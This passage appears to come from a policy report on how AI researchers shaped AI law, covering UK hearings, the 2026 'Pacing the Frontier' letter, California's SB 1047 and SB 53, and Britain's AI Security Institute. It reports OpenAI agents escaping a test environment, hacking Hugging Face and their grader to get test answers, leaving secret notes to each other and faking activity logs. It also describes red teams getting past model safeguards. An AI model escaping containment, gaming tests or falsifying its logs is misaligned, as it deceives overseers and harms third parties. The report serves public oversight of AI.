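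They are probably right about Guterres, who mentioned no dissent. Sunak is a counterexample. When he quoted the statement, he added that there was "a real debate", that some experts thought it would never happen, and that people need not lose sleep over it. He wanted to act anyway because the consequences would be so serious. A leader can know that the field is divided and still make the risk a priority. The statement did not require agreement that extinction was likely, and researchers surveyed later that year typically put the chance at about 5 per cent.

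The sceptics' case has also weakened since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025. One argument they describe, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that systems which learn from human behaviour will not do better than humans. That is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of 2026. Other sceptical arguments, such as the slow spread of new technology through the economy, are still open.

Fisher and Severini point out that the "AI expert community" that politicians defer to includes company heads and think-tank staff as well as computer scientists. They propose a broader idea of expertise, which would bring in historians and economists, who have more to offer on how technologies develop over decades than on whether a particular model is safe.

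### A Hawking quotation in 2025

On 17 December 2025, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two American professors by video. Lord Alton, the chairman, opened by quoting Stephen Hawking's warning that humans "couldn't compete" with AI. Nicola Blackwood had opened the May 2016 Commons hearing similarly, by citing Musk.

One witness was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The other was Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies how AI affects work and education and does not count as an AI researcher under the rule used here. According to the uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2025), the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne had received *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, "someone I have never heard of", with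 a recommendation from the actor Stephen Fry on the back cover. Swayne asked the witnesses to rate their worry about superintelligent AI from one to ten.

Yampolskiy put himself at eleven. Mollick put himself at four or five, but told the members not to let that discourage them from listening to "the 11s". When Swayne asked whether to build a bunker, Yampolskiy said bunkers would not help and the only chance was not to build such a system. He wanted Britain to declare uncontrolled superintelligence a threat to national security and ban its development, ideally with other countries, as governments had done with chemical weapons. Mollick recommended a fast-moving public body that would stay close to the latest systems, because officials he met often confused today's AI with older kinds.

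Politicians were much more willing to discuss extinction than they had been in 2016, but they still came to the subject through a famous physicist and a famous actor. The committee's choice of researcher was also no more representative. The MPs of 2016 had heard two AI researchers who dismissed the danger, while this committee heard one of the most alarmed people in the field. A member who knew the field only from these hearings could easily have concluded that it had swung from one extreme to the other, when the typical researcher's view had been somewhere in between throughout.

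Yampolskiy also relied less on technical knowledge than his title might suggest. He cited prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, for his forecast that AI would reach human level between 2027 and 2030. Mollick gave an example of how badly forecasters of all kinds had done. In 2022, some of the best forecasters put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and insiders put it at 8 per cent. Two companies' systems won gold in 2025. The insiders were closer, but not by enough to justify planning on their advice.

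The two professors agreed that large technology companies could not regulate themselves. Mollick argued that the companies want to grow and cannot foresee all the effects of their products. Yampolskiy argued that they do not know how to control what they are building, so it hardly matters whether anyone trusts them. Within a year, several company heads were saying something similar.

### The letter of July 2026

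By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies had new reasons for concern. In June Anthropic called for a way for companies around the world to pause together, and disclosed that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. On 21 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face. Russell had wanted a kill switch for this sort of event.

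A week later, 1,134 people who worked for companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that these companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. They asked the US government to help develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, in case that became necessary. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains.

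They wanted government help because of the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' title. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slower, safer race. If one slows down alone, it loses customers and staff to the other, and the dangerous system arrives almost as soon. So each keeps going, whatever the other does, and both end up in the fast race neither wanted. A promise to slow down would not solve this unless each company could check that the other was keeping it.

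The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped train the famous image-recognition network of 2012. By early August Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324. The signatories all worked for companies in the industry but were not necessarily all researchers, as SiliconANGLE's headline described them in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signatories in a copy of the first day's list, nearly a quarter of the names on it. Some employees evidently still did not want to be seen raising the subject, even when their chief executives had signed.

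### Amodei's proposals

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing that companies must slow down. He said that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. He also cited the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call within hours. Musk, the best-known outsider of 2014, now spoke as the head of an AI company.

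Washington did little in response, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described "political intransigence" there. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House at the end of September.

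On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its main elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even training.
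- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A much stronger new model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that the suggested wait is 60 to 90 days. They also report that Altman and Greg Brockman called on the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. In 2018, Brockman had told Congress that existing agencies were well suited to overseeing AI.

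Amodei still opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would pair domestic limits with tighter controls on chip sales to China.

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry steers the public body meant to oversee it. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. This is a fair objection to compulsory audits if the law covers small models. Amodei's outline is for frontier models, so the strength of the objection largely depends on how Congress would define them. The objection is weaker against a waiting period, which most burdens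 the company with the strongest model.

### Company heads as the new prestigious commentators

The heads of AI companies now have much of the public influence that Hawking and Musk had in 2014, and lawmakers have begun to complain about them in similar terms. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Republican senator Bernie Moreno objected to Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary", and that Democratic congressman Ro Khanna said nobody could trust billionaires "to make decisions to keep us safe".

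Galanos's label "expanding expert" only partly fits Amodei, Hassabis and Altman. Amodei wrote research papers on AI safety before he ran a company, and Hassabis is also a researcher, so both have contributory expertise in how AI systems behave. Altman's career has mostly been in business. All three are outside their fields when they predict the effect of export controls on China or draft a statute, much as Hawking was when he spoke about AI.

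Their financial stake is a more serious problem, and one Hawking did not have. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks Amodei's September proposals all benefited Anthropic because they would require rivals to adopt testing that it already did. Karpf also accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself, but this accusation is harder to defend after the November outline, in which Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop Anthropic's training runs.

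A draft bill from Anthropic supports Karpf's suspicion better than the essays do. According to Curi, the bill would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed, and a senior Anthropic official later retreated from parts of it. Officials were also annoyed that Amodei had met President Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company said it briefed the White House once it had finished its reviews. Whatever the reason for the delay, the government had to wait for the company to report the incidents.

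The usual reply is that these people know the systems best and are asking for limits on themselves. Much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 does come from the companies. But because the companies know the most, they also decide what others get to know. Amodei conceded this about Anthropic's long safety reports, in a sentence quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026): "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

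Asking for limits is not necessarily a sacrifice either. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Acting alone is better evidence of sincerity, because the company bears the cost itself. Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January and now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving later ones. The delay must have been expensive, but the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants the law to impose. In a prisoner's dilemma, a sincere company would do less alone than it wants the law to require of everyone, but a company that only wanted to look responsible might do the same.

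Governments can rely on Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who do not run AI companies, for the case that the danger deserves attention, so they do not have to determine Amodei's motives. To work out the details of a law, such as how long the wait should be and which models it should cover, officials need people who can read a company's evidence and tell the company when it is wrong. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that this requires "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

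## California's AI safety bills, with AI researchers on both sides

California tried to regulate frontier models more than two years before Amodei published his outline. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophe. Some AI researchers helped write the bill, and others campaigned to stop it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and, exactly a year later, signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53.

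### What SB 1047 required

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes it and helps a legislator draft it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, is an AI researcher, so the field was involved in the drafting, unlike in Brussels.

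*Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), as passed in August 2024, covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) and more than $100 million of computing power. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety plan covering how to test it and when to switch it off. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on infrastructure that killed many people or did $500 million of damage, or something comparably grave. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

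Only the state's Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking these rules, although employees punished or silenced for reporting dangers could have asked a court to order the company to stop. If a violation had done harm or put the public in imminent danger, the developer could have been fined up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. A company that had spent $100 million would have risked a fine of $10 million, then $30 million. The Attorney General could also have asked for damages or a court order.

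The bill would also have given AI researchers a permanent role. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have included two academics with expertise in AI, a specialist in AI safety and someone from the open-source community, alongside experts on weapons and cybersecurity. Nobody with a financial interest in a regulated company could have joined. The board would have had to approve the yearly updates to the computing threshold.

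### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every parameter (another name for the weights described earlier) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations per parameter. This gives a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

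Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³)), which is just below the threshold. Doubling the tokens would raise the total to 1.8 × 10²⁶, which is above it. Meta trained its largest open model of July 2024, which had 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so SB 1047 would not have covered the model.

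The price condition could also have changed which models counted. In 2024, a chip could realistically do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. If the price of computing halves, the same training run costs $69 million and the law no longer covers the model, even though it is just as capable.

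A more basic problem is that the number of operations used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Newsom objected on these grounds in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), writing that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones or more so. Training also takes less computing power as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only a tenth as many a little over two years later. The threshold also ignores the computing power a model uses after training to work through a problem at length before answering.

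A drafter who doesn't know the technology could easily make the rule worse. For example, a limit on the number of parameters would ignore the fact that many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. A model with 500 billion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time needs about a tenth of the computing power in the example. The rule also has to define what counts as training. If the company in the example stops at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, SB 1047 left it unclear whether to add the two. Wiener and his colleagues settled the question in SB 53 by counting all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which puts this model above the threshold at 1.1 × 10²⁶.

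Computing power is still a sensible first filter. A company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model for dangerous abilities, and an outsider can check the estimate against the company's chips and electricity. But a legislature that uses this filter needs someone to keep adjusting it.

### What the researchers disagreed about

In August 2024 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders that SB 1047 was the bare minimum for effective regulation. They pointed out that it demanded little of developers, who would assess the risks themselves and would not need a licence or the government's permission to train a model. The three researchers were deeply concerned about the next generation of AI, but their argument required only that a catastrophe would be severe enough to justify some testing, even if it was unlikely.

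Fei-Fei Li, who had testified to Congress in 2018, attacked the bill that month in *Fortune*. She argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, discourage companies from releasing open models that universities rely on, and do nothing about harms such as bias and faked videos. She called the threshold arbitrary. Andrew Ng wanted the state to regulate applications of AI rather than the models, which he compared to electric motors that can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Yann LeCun also thought governments should regulate applications. He expected that making developers liable for the misuse of their technology would stop them from developing it.

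Part of the dispute was technical, and evidence could help settle it. Li warned that the compulsory "kill switch" would deter programmers from building on open models, because someone might turn those models off. This fear was largely misplaced, since the bill as passed required only that developers be able to shut down copies they controlled, which excluded copies on other people's computers.

Her objection about modified models was stronger. A developer would have remained responsible for copies that other people fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million worth of computing power. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues had removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200, so a developer who releases a model openly cannot count on its safeguards lasting. The experiment didn't settle who should bear that risk, because supporters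 of SB 1047 could also cite it to argue that open models should be tested before release, since nobody can recall or repair them afterward.

That remaining disagreement was political. It concerned whether the benefits of open models justify some added danger, whether the maker or the misuser should pay for harm, and whether a state should act before Congress does. Expertise in neural networks gave Li, Ng, LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Russell no special authority on these questions. The probability of a catastrophe was a separate question. The researchers disagreed about it as widely as they had in the surveys, and no experiment available in 2024 could resolve it.

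Several participants had money at stake. Li had just founded an AI company with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that fought the bill. LeCun worked for Meta, and Ng ran a fund that invests in AI start-ups. On the other side, Hendrycks had co-founded a company that tests AI systems and might have gained customers from compulsory audits. He gave up his stake that July. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill in September, some of them against their employers' position.

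### The veto and the working group

The Assembly passed the final bill 48–16 and the Senate passed it 30–9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Eight of California's members of Congress had asked Newsom to stop it. They called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to an article published two years later by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited Li in opposing the bill. Musk supported it.

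Newsom's reasons for the veto do not fit together well, because he faulted the bill as both too narrow and too broad. He wrote that it might give the public "a false sense of security" because it left out smaller models, and he also complained that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. But he rejected the argument that California should wait for a disaster, and he did not call the danger science fiction. He wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, meaning evidence about where they were heading.

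He asked three people to lead the work: Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley. Li is an AI researcher, and Chayes, a mathematician and computer scientist, is a borderline case. Their 20 named collaborators included established AI researchers such as Percy Liang and Dawn Song, so this time researchers wrote the text. The 24 outside reviewers of their draft came from both sides of the argument and included Bengio and Lessig, who had signed the letter for SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist sceptical about forecasts of existential risk.

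In June 2025, the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which neither endorsed nor opposed any bill. They wrote that AI could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm and that "experts disagree on the probability of these risks", then described what the state could do despite that disagreement. They called their approach "trust but verify". They argued that companies know the most about their models, so the state should use that knowledge, but it should also make them publish information and give others the means to check it.

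Bommasani and colleagues also argued that policymakers should count simulations, adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. This answered the members of Congress who had dismissed the danger as hypothetical. By their standard, a test in which a model helps plan an attack is evidence even if nobody has carried out such an attack.

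They mainly recommended public reporting by companies, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation with legal protection for the evaluators, an incident reporting system, and thresholds that officials can revise or replace. They did not recommend a ban on releasing dangerous models.

### What SB 53 kept

Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to draw on the report, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The law's opening findings, reproduced online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), include a sentence copied almost word for word from the report, about how policymakers can "leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". This is more direct evidence of researchers' influence on an official text than in any of the earlier cases, though the findings create no legal duties.

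| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power | Over 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | The company writes its own, publishes it and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
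| Shutdown | Compulsory capability | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of computing power, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the threshold | Agency rules, with the expert board's approval | The Department of Technology advises the legislature |

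Wiener's new bill followed the panel's advice on public reporting and incidents, and part of its advice on whistleblowers. The bill's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes that limit to late amendments. An engineer who noticed a danger while doing other work would have to rely on older, more general laws. The legislature kept very little of the panel's advice on outside evaluation. A company has to describe its use of outside evaluators and report how far they were involved with each new model, but it does not have to give them access. The law does not protect evaluators who work without the company's permission.

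The expert board was also removed. The Department of Technology must consult academics, industry and others when it reviews the definitions each year, but AI researchers have no seats or vote. The largest fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to it.

### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and within weeks OpenAI became the first company accused of violating it, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's published framework therefore required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also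 act on its own for long periods, that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

SB 53 lets companies write their own plans, and violations of a vague plan are harder to prove. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones. To judge OpenAI's defence, the Attorney General would need someone who could assess those tests. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

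In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a test they were taking. The attack was close to what supporters of SB 1047 had warned about, but the state official who handles incident reports told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. SB 53 has four kinds of reportable incident, and three require actual harm, at minimum an injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet. They object that officials often cannot tell whether an incident demonstrates greater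 risk until they have the details a report is supposed to supply.

When they wrote, in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left secret notes for one another, that 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This is much stronger evidence of deception than was available at the August hearing. But the state did not obtain it through SB 53. OpenAI let the investigators in, limited them to 18 days of activity although it had noticed irregularities in May, and had them agree not to examine whether its safeguards and response had been adequate.

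Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and the bill's text mostly supports him. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request or if important controls failed, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could still have argued, though less easily, that the incident had not "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. Compulsory annual audits would have begun in January 2026. The auditors might have found the weak test environment before the agents did, or missed it as OpenAI's staff had.

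The public cannot judge how well the rest of the system works. CalMatters (2025) noted before the law took effect that companies' reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public records requests. The first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying".

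OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, says that such rules might be necessary but could also be a "moat" against smaller rivals, much as Sacks later argued about Amodei's plan. OpenAI had made the same argument the year before. The danger to start-ups is limited as long as the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In November, Newsom's office announced further steps towards compulsory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

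The panel's approach has spread to New York and Illinois, which have passed similar laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules by acting early or leave people unprotected by waiting. They concede that California needs better outside evaluation and fuller incident reports, and that it has yet to address AI that automates AI research.

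### Can divided experts guide a law?

The debate over SB 1047 seems to support the view that a divided field cannot guide policy. A governor could cite Hinton and Bengio to justify signing the bill, or their fellow Turing Award winner LeCun to justify vetoing it. If politicians choose experts who support conclusions they have already reached, including more AI researchers helps them defend their decisions but doesn't change them.

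The working group is a good counterexample to this. Li had opposed the bill and Bengio had supported it, yet she led a report that he reviewed, and the legislature turned part of that report into law. Researchers can agree on disclosure more easily than on the danger because both sides expect disclosure to help. Those who think the risk is tiny expect disclosures to show little, while those who think it is large expect them to give warning. The White House's 2016 report on AI made much the same argument about superintelligence.

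But the researchers may have agreed less than they appear to. A reviewer does not necessarily endorse the final text, and neither LeCun and Ng nor Hinton and Russell were among the named contributors and reviewers. Newsom chose the leaders just after vetoing a stricter bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, so the experts' views do not fully explain why the law is mild.

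The dispute about danger resurfaced in the details of the disclosure rules. People who fear loss of control want reports of near misses above all, while people who consider it far-fetched have little reason to collect them. A rule that mostly requires reports only after injury or damage therefore favours the sceptics, even though it looks neutral. The panel may be partly to blame, because its report's summary presented incident reporting as a way to monitor AI after release, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test.

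The panel got a law passed where there had been none, and its failures in 2026 were specific enough for legislators to correct. But the law came later than SB 1047 would have. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have put state policy roughly two years ahead. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the eight members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level.

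Some of the experts who shaped California's approach have since changed employers. *Trust but Verify* lists Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, as now at Anthropic. Another of its writers, Michael Chen, has moved from Oxford to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports.

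## Technical staff inside government

Governments that need someone to assess a company's tests, as California needed for OpenAI's, can employ AI researchers. Employees can read every draft, run tests and keep asking questions when a company's explanation makes no sense, which a witness who testifies for a morning cannot do. The US Congress had its own technical staff for more than 20 years before closing their office.

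### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and first funded it in 1974. The most important reason, according to Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995), was to get technical advice independent of the executive branch. Congressional committees requested studies, and OTA staff carried them out with panels of outside specialists, usually setting out several options without recommending one. According to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, OTA produced nearly 800 reports, on subjects from energy to computers, and released them all to Congress and the public at the same time.

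The office could contradict powerful people. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles. The next year the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, wrote in a paper for the office that a perfect or near-perfect shield was too remote a prospect to be the basis of national policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office stood by it. Advocates of technical staff want someone to do the same for AI by comparing official and commercial claims with what the technology can do.

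Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. Some thought the office wasteful and hostile to their party. Others argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere, an objection that Kunkle traces to the debates over its creation. The House voted to move the office's functions to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million. An attempt to save the office failed in the Senate by 54 votes to 45, as COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) records. It closed in September 1995. The closure saved $22 million a year and eliminated 200 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). Amo Houghton, a Republican, thanked the staff in *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995) for "objective, thorough analysis".

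The harm from losing the office is hard to judge, because nobody knows which laws would have been better if it had survived. The drop in output is easier to measure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) took over some of the work in 2002. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) reports that the GAO had produced 16 technology assessments by 2019, or about one a year, compared with about 35 a year from the old office. This comparison slightly understates the GAO's work, because the agency also covers technology in its ordinary audits. But when members of Congress asked in June 2018 how far off general AI was, the GAO's chief scientist could only relay what a group of experts had told the agency a year earlier.

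In 2018 Congress ordered a study of whether it needed a new source of technical advice. The National Academy of Public Administration, which carried out the study, recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a small office for a science and technology adviser. Members such as Bill Foster were asking for the OTA's return, but the study did not evaluate that option because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, Congress had been building up the GAO instead. The GAO set up a new science and technology office in 2019 and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140.

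A revived OTA would be better suited to questions about AI liability or employment than to judging individual models. The original OTA's major studies often took well over a year, which is too slow for a model that its developer will replace in a few months. It also mostly analysed evidence that others had produced, and had no laboratory for testing missiles or computers.

### Fellows in congressional offices

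After 1995, charities funded some of the technical help that Congress no longer paid for. TechCongress, which placed its first fellows in 2016, pays technologists to work for a member or committee, usually for about a year, and has placed more than 100. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, runs a similar programme for AI and biotechnology that also places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks. Not all the fellows are AI researchers by this report's definition, but many know enough to question one, and they are available when a bill changes late at night.

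The main criticism concerns who pays. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that Horizon fellows were working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies with money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was a leading funder of work on existential risk from AI and had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on distant catastrophes and encourage rules that suited the leading companies. Two months later Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported a programme with AI fellows in Senate offices.

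A fellow's host decides what the fellow works on, and neither report showed that a funder had dictated a clause in a bill. A funder's influence would more likely come through selection. If a funder that worries about extinction supports the training of many candidates, members will hear that view more often than they would from a random sample of the field, even if every fellow is honest. A company-funded programme could produce the opposite bias. Congress could avoid both biases by paying for the posts itself, as it did with the OTA.

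### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain went further than any other country in hiring AI researchers into government. In May 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in Downing Street. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating, and that the pace was "surprising even to them", according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The three men prompted the government to act, and they headed companies that it would later test.

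The government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce that summer under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Its initial funding was £100 million, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Yoshua Bengio joined its advisory board, and Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, became its research director. In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, which the next government renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It now has £360 million of government money and about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

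To hire such people, the institute had to supplement ordinary civil service pay. AISI's August 2026 advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists each salary as an ordinary base plus a "technical allowance". At the top grade, the allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base of £74,605, for a total of £145,000. This is still far less than the multimillion-dollar packages that The New York Times reports many of the staff gave up. Some of them described the job as a government "tour of duty". The institute also offers things that a university cannot easily match, including early access to unreleased models and direct contact with the Prime Minister's office.

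The job in the same advertisement requires someone technically fluent enough to be in "constant conversation with technical staff" and to represent the institute across government, but who need not be a machine-learning researcher. A government has thus created a paid job for someone with very nearly what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

The institute tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and tries to get past their safeguards. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its "red team", which plays the attacker, took about six hours to get hacking advice out of a new version of ChatGPT. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The team found a weakness that the developer had missed, which is good evidence that researchers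 in government can check companies' claims.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it did not release because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks everywhere. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Around that time it also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled person would usually need. A minister could therefore ask a government employee whether Anthropic's alarm was justified or just publicity.

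Companies give this access voluntarily. AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how companies trained the models they test. If the institute embarrassed a company badly enough, the company could stop cooperating, and Britain could do little about it. AISI also works with the companies in other ways, including through a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Such partnerships probably teach its staff things they could not learn otherwise, but they also mean the institute would lose more if a company stopped cooperating.

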